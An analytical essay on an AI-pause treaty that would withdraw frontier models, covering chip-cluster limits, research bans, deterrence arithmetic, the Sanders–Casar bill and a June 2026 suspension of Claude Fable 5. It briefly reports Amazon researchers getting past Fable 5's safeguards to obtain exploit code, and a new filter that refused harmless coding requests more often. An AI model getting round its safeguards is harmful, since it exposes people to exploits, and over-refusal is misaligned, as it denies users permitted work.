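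A company could also run a permitted model for a long time on each problem, train the model on its best answers, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence that laboratories do this, but the cost of generating such data is falling fast. By the study's median estimate, the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level falls 73-fold a year. Inspectors who checked only for training would see a permitted model answering questions, which the treaty allows. They might notice when the company trained on the results, because the draft makes developers disclose their training data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

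### The ban on research

The cluster limit holds for long only if k stays close to 1, which depends on the treaty's restrictions on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

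Lowering the registration limit would not help much. Sixteen H100s perform 10²¹ operations in less than a day, but two need only six days. The main obstacle for a secret researcher is getting enough chips for later, larger experiments, which are needed because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Suppose that before the treaty, algorithms improved tenfold each year, and that the pace of improvement is proportional to effort. This assumption is crude, but it shows how much the cluster limit depends on the ban.

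| Research effort after the treaty | Gain from algorithms over two years | Cluster limit needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100-fold | 0.16 chips |
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 10 chips |
| 1% | 1.05-fold | 15 chips |

A lower frontier makes this part of the treaty easier to enforce. The ban works partly because few people have the skills to advance the field, but Scher expects AI systems to take over much of that work, and copies of a capable model are harder to find than human experts. If those copies multiplied the remaining research effort tenfold, progress under the 10 per cent assumption would return to its old pace. Permitted models that are worse at research could contribute less, so a rewind that actually removed the better ones would help keep k down.

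That benefit is smaller if the list of permitted methods has a later cut-off than the list of models. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, nine months of extra methods would make a legal run 5.6 times as efficient as one that used only methods from before the model cut-off. The MIRI ceiling leaves enough margin for this, but a ceiling closer to the permitted frontier might not.

### What smaller clusters mean for inspectors

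Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is already far below that, and they chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect by their physical signs. At about a kilowatt per chip, sixteen chips draw as much power as a few homes with electric heating, and two draw about as much as a kettle. Neither cluster would show up on a satellite image or stand out in a power company's records.

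The number of places to search also rises. A violator with 16,000 hidden chips would need 1,000 sites to stay within a limit of 16 chips per site, and 8,000 sites if the limit were two. Spreading the chips out this way would hinder a violator who wanted to link them for one large training run. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model this way would take tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

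A lower ceiling weakens that protection. A violator needs only 32 H100s to perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, so two unregistered clusters of 16 would be enough if they worked together efficiently. If the danger began at 10²³ FLOP, four chips in one room would be enough. Someone running a withdrawn model would not need to link sites, because each site could run its own copy.

A lower limit would also apply to more people who have done nothing wrong. Very few individuals own sixteen H100s, but two cost about $62,500 at 2025 prices, which a small company or a university department might easily spend. Under the draft's rules for registered clusters, the government would have to update its entry for that department every 90 days. Moving the chips to another building would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

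Governments could avoid inspecting thousands of offices by having small owners move their chips into larger data centres and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest demand. Barnett would start earlier, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. This would reduce the number of new small clusters but would not affect chips that people already own.

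Under the draft, the head of the agency could lower the cluster limit or the FLOP ceilings at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. So a treaty that relied on tightening its limits as algorithms improved would need both governments to agree each time.

### Whether older models allow more chips

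*AI breakout time* suggests that a treaty could allow twice as many chips if the best permitted model were the first Claude Fable 5 instead of GPT-6. This looks like the opposite of MIRI's conclusion, but the limit in *AI breakout time* covers all the chips an organisation may hold, mostly in registered data centres, while MIRI's covers clusters that nobody monitors. A treaty could in principle raise the limit on total holdings and lower the limit on unmonitored clusters.

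Whether raising the total would be safe depends on which model a violator has. The table below reuses the invented numbers for models at 70 and 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability, and again assumes that a violator with twice the chips works twice as fast.

| Permitted model and chip limit | Breakout time from the permitted model | Breakout time for a violator who kept the 80% model |
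|---|---|---|
| 80%, N chips | 7 months | 7 months |
| 70%, N chips | 13 months | 7 months |
| 70%, 2N chips | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |

If everyone has given up the 80 per cent model, doubling the chip limit returns the breakout time to about what it was before the rewind. If one state has kept a copy, the doubling halves that state's breakout time, so the treaty has made it more dangerous than a freeze would have. To guard against a hidden copy, negotiators would have to leave the chip limit at N and accept that the rewind does not lengthen that state's breakout time.

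Open models undermine the case for allowing extra chips in return for a lower frontier, even if nobody cheats on deletion. A violator in December 2026 could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores the first Fable 5 by Raschka's figures, so a chip limit based on Fable 5 would be too high. The essay's rule for open models above the permitted level would require the authority to take back at least some of the extra chips.

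## What withdrawal costs and what a cheat would gain

A cut-off date does little if governments won't agree to it, or if companies agree and then cheat. No treaty has yet forced anyone to destroy a frontier model. But in June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models out of service, and most users waited nineteen days to regain access to one of them.

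### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

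Americans could still lawfully use the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore cut off everyone's access to those models, though its older models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

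| Date | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public (Fable 5), a few partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department order | Nobody |
| 26 June | Partial exemption for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the controls | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public (Fable 5), approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

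Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gives the number of exempted institutions. Mythos users elsewhere waited longer, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the model had "stunted" some allies' cyber capabilities. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Fable 5 also came back slightly worse for some work. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within days some users complained that the model performed worse, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*.

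### Why a suspension says little about destruction

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, even one "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It also shows that a treaty that let only some people keep a model would need a way to identify them in advance.

Losing access to Fable 5 probably caused much less disruption than a rewind would. Customers had used it for only three days, so few could have built much around it, and Anthropic told them it was working to restore access. A rewind in December 2026 with a cut-off at the end of 2025 would withdraw models that people had relied on for six months or more, with no promise of return.

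The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence about taking a model off the market but almost none about destroying one, because nobody had to delete anything. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore the model the day after the government lifted the controls. It never had to convince a foreign government that it had no copies left.

The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not an export. Export law is also a poor fit for a whitelist, because a whitelist has to bind a country's own citizens. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* adds that the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic, and some people suspected a political motive.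 A cut-off date that applied to every company would at least avoid that suspicion.

Anthropic obeyed but objected strongly. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". A date chosen to lengthen the breakout time would be hard to justify to a company on those terms, because its model would be withdrawn for what someone else might build with it.

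### Revenue, software and idle chips

A company that loses its newest model loses the premium customers pay for it. For a week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions for up to half of a customer's usage limit. After that, subscribers had to buy credits. In June they could switch to OpenAI, but under a rewind OpenAI would lose its newest models too. Most customers would presumably make do with older models, so the industry might lose less revenue than Anthropic's experience suggests.

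Businesses that have built software around a model would have to retest that software with an older one, and some of it would no longer work. According to Anthropic, Tata Consultancy Services is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and DXC is integrating it into systems that banks and airlines use. A bank that has spent months checking a model's answers can't switch to another model immediately. Negotiators could give such customers six months' notice, but that would also give anyone who wanted to hide a copy of the model time to do so.

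The largest cost might come from switching off chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would have cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, excluding buildings and power. Under a rewind, they could all keep running older models if inspectors could tell which model each site was using. Otherwise, governments might have to switch most of them off. Barnett points out that this would eliminate the economic benefits of inference, which include the benefits of the permitted models. A rewind that started before the inspection tools were ready could therefore cost far more than the withdrawn models were worth.

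### Defensive security work

Defenders use the newest models to find software flaws before attackers do. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order, it started with American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Governments negotiating a rewind would probably ask for the same exemption, and each exempt site would then hold a lawful copy of a withdrawn model.

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 suggests that the loss would be limited for routine work, since much weaker models found the flaws in the Amazon report. But the company also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so defenders would miss it most on the hardest problems. Attackers who ignored the treaty could keep using the best open model, so a deep rewind could leave law-abiding defenders with worse tools than their attackers.

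### The American lead and the Chinese one

In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). This is a strong objection to an American rewind that China doesn't join, but a weaker one to a treaty that binds both countries, provided each believes the other is complying.

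Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that Washington would not accept a freeze it couldn't verify and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. He prefers limits that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. Amir probably underrates how visible large training runs are, which makes his argument less convincing against a freeze. It applies fully to a rewind, because a country that honestly deletes its best model is worse off if its rival has kept its own.

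A rewind restores the gap between the two countries at the cut-off date, so which one gives up more depends on how the gap has changed since then. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model scored about 146.5 at the end of December 2025 and 153.6 at the end of June 2026, nearly nine points behind the best American model each time. The table gives one estimate for China that assumes it still trails by nine points, and another that assumes it trails by about three months, as Raschka's comparison of open and closed models suggests. At the usual pace of progress, three months is 3.6 points.

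| Cut-off | Points the US gives up | Points China gives up if it trails by 9 now | Points China gives up if it trails by 3.6 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 (freeze) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of June 2026 | 11.5 | About 11 | About 17 |
| End of December 2025 | 18.9 | About 19 | About 24 |

If China has been catching up, it would give up more capability than the United States under either rewind. American negotiators would then find an early cut-off attractive, and Chinese negotiators would have a reason to insist on a freeze.

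In practice the United States might still lose more. Its strongest models are closed, so their developers could actually withdraw them, while people everywhere have already downloaded China's strongest open model. If users in both countries quietly kept running Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American lead would disappear. American companies also earn money by selling access to their best models, whereas Moonshot AI gives its weights away. However, Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. The United States would therefore gain most if a treaty allowed more chips in return for weaker models.

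### What a hidden copy is worth

Under a freeze, anyone may run an existing model, so a company gains nothing by running one in secret. To get ahead, it would have to train a stronger model, which takes many chips and a long time. Under a rewind, a company that has secretly kept Fable 5.2 is ahead as soon as it loads the file, and its lead is the gap between that model and the best permitted one.

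A cheat with a hidden copy would also stay ahead for as long as the treaty holds, because the pause bars rivals from catching up. In ordinary competition, they would probably close a nine-month lead within a year.

Barnett argues that a treaty needs both a real prospect of detection and consequences for violators. As a formula, let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violator in a given year, *F* the penalty and *G* what the violator gains in that year. Cheating doesn't pay if

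p × F > G

Suppose, for illustration, that each point above the permitted level on Epoch AI's index is worth $1 billion a year to a company, and that the penalty is $30 billion.

| | Three-month rewind | Nine-month rewind |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between withdrawn and permitted models | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Gain from a hidden copy | $3.5 billion a year | $10.5 billion a year |
| Yearly chance of detection needed | 12% | 35% |
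| Penalty needed if that chance is only 10% | $35 billion | $105 billion |

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $6 billion a year. That would deter a cheat under the three-month rewind but not under the nine-month one. A longer treaty wouldn't change this, because the cheat's gains accumulate along with the risk.

A cheat's head start may also grow faster than the gap between the hidden model and the permitted one. In the earlier breakout illustration, a violator with a hidden 80 per cent model was six months ahead of one starting from a permitted 70 per cent model and 14 months ahead of one starting from a 60 per cent model, so doubling the gap more than doubled the head start.

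Open models somewhat reduce the value of a hidden copy of a closed one. Someone willing to break the law could run the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a hidden copy of Fable 5.2 adds only the difference in capability between the two. But if the cut-off sets the permitted level below Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone who has downloaded that model would be tempted to keep using it, and they far outnumber the people who could have kept a copy of a closed model.

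Deterrence works best against heavy use in registered data centres, where random checks could make detection almost certain, and worst against a stored copy that nobody runs. If inspectors had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of finding such a copy, a $30 billion penalty would mean an expected cost of $30 million a year. A government that feared its rival had kept a copy might consider that a small cost for keeping its own as insurance.

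### Penalties that states would carry out

Governments can fine or close a company, but they can't do that to another state. Barnett says enforcement might in extreme cases require military force, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. He also thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish others. That is plausible when the violation is a secret run to train something stronger than any existing model, but much less plausible when it is a few servers running a model that was on public sale the year before.

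A state that caught another cheating could more credibly threaten to bring back its own withdrawn models, which would cancel the cheat's advantage. It could do so only if it had stored the weights, perhaps under joint seal, instead of destroying them. But storing the weights gives up much of the breakout time that destroying them is supposed to add.

### Would the Sanders–Casar bill outlaw present models?

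The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, shows how hard it is to define in law which models must be withdrawn. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could successfully plot humanity's destruction or loss of power. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had staff and clear rules. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell them.

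The dispute is about the six "precursor" traits that the bill forbids. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and penalizes reckless as well as deliberate violations. The list includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, the ability to get around restrictions, and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do the last two, so Reason thinks the bill would outlaw those models.

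The sponsors presented the bill more mildly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence but only a temporary pause in advanced AI development. The charters support this milder reading, since there would be no reason to license advanced models if the law banned them all. One could also read "automate" as doing the whole job without people, which no existing model can do.

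Reason's reading of the wording is still the more convincing one. The clause covers a system that greatly accelerates research even if people remain in charge. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which arguably meets that test. Because the ban covers possession, a company could not comply just by taking the model off the market. On this reading, the bill would order a rewind without a cut-off date, and courts would have to decide model by model how far back it went.

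Sanders and Casar's bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These penalties would strongly deter an American executive, but not a foreign government. The bill makes international agreements a goal of American policy, but its domestic pause would begin at once, so Bessent's objection applies to it directly.

### The cost of a pause that fails

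Supporters of a rewind can accept that it has all these drawbacks and still think it worthwhile. *AI breakout time* argues that destroying some models is better than finding out too late that a violator needed only four months. Barnett, who would let people keep using existing models, also expects the immediate harms of restraint to be smaller than the risks of continued development. If a failed pause could end in human extinction, even a small increase in the chance that a pause succeeds would justify giving up a year of better software.

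This reply assumes that the rewind improves the pause's chances, which it might not if a state kept a hidden copy of a withdrawn model. The reply also assumes that governments would be as willing to sign a rewind as a freeze, which is doubtful because a rewind would require them to give up more and trust each other more.

If a freeze had a 40 per cent chance of being signed by the major powers and a 70 per cent chance of then holding, the overall chance of a working pause would be 28 per cent. A rewind with a 25 per cent chance of being signed and an 85 per cent chance of then holding would give 21 per cent. It would need a 33 per cent chance of being signed to match the freeze. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a safer treaty can leave the world less safe if the major powers are much less likely to sign it.
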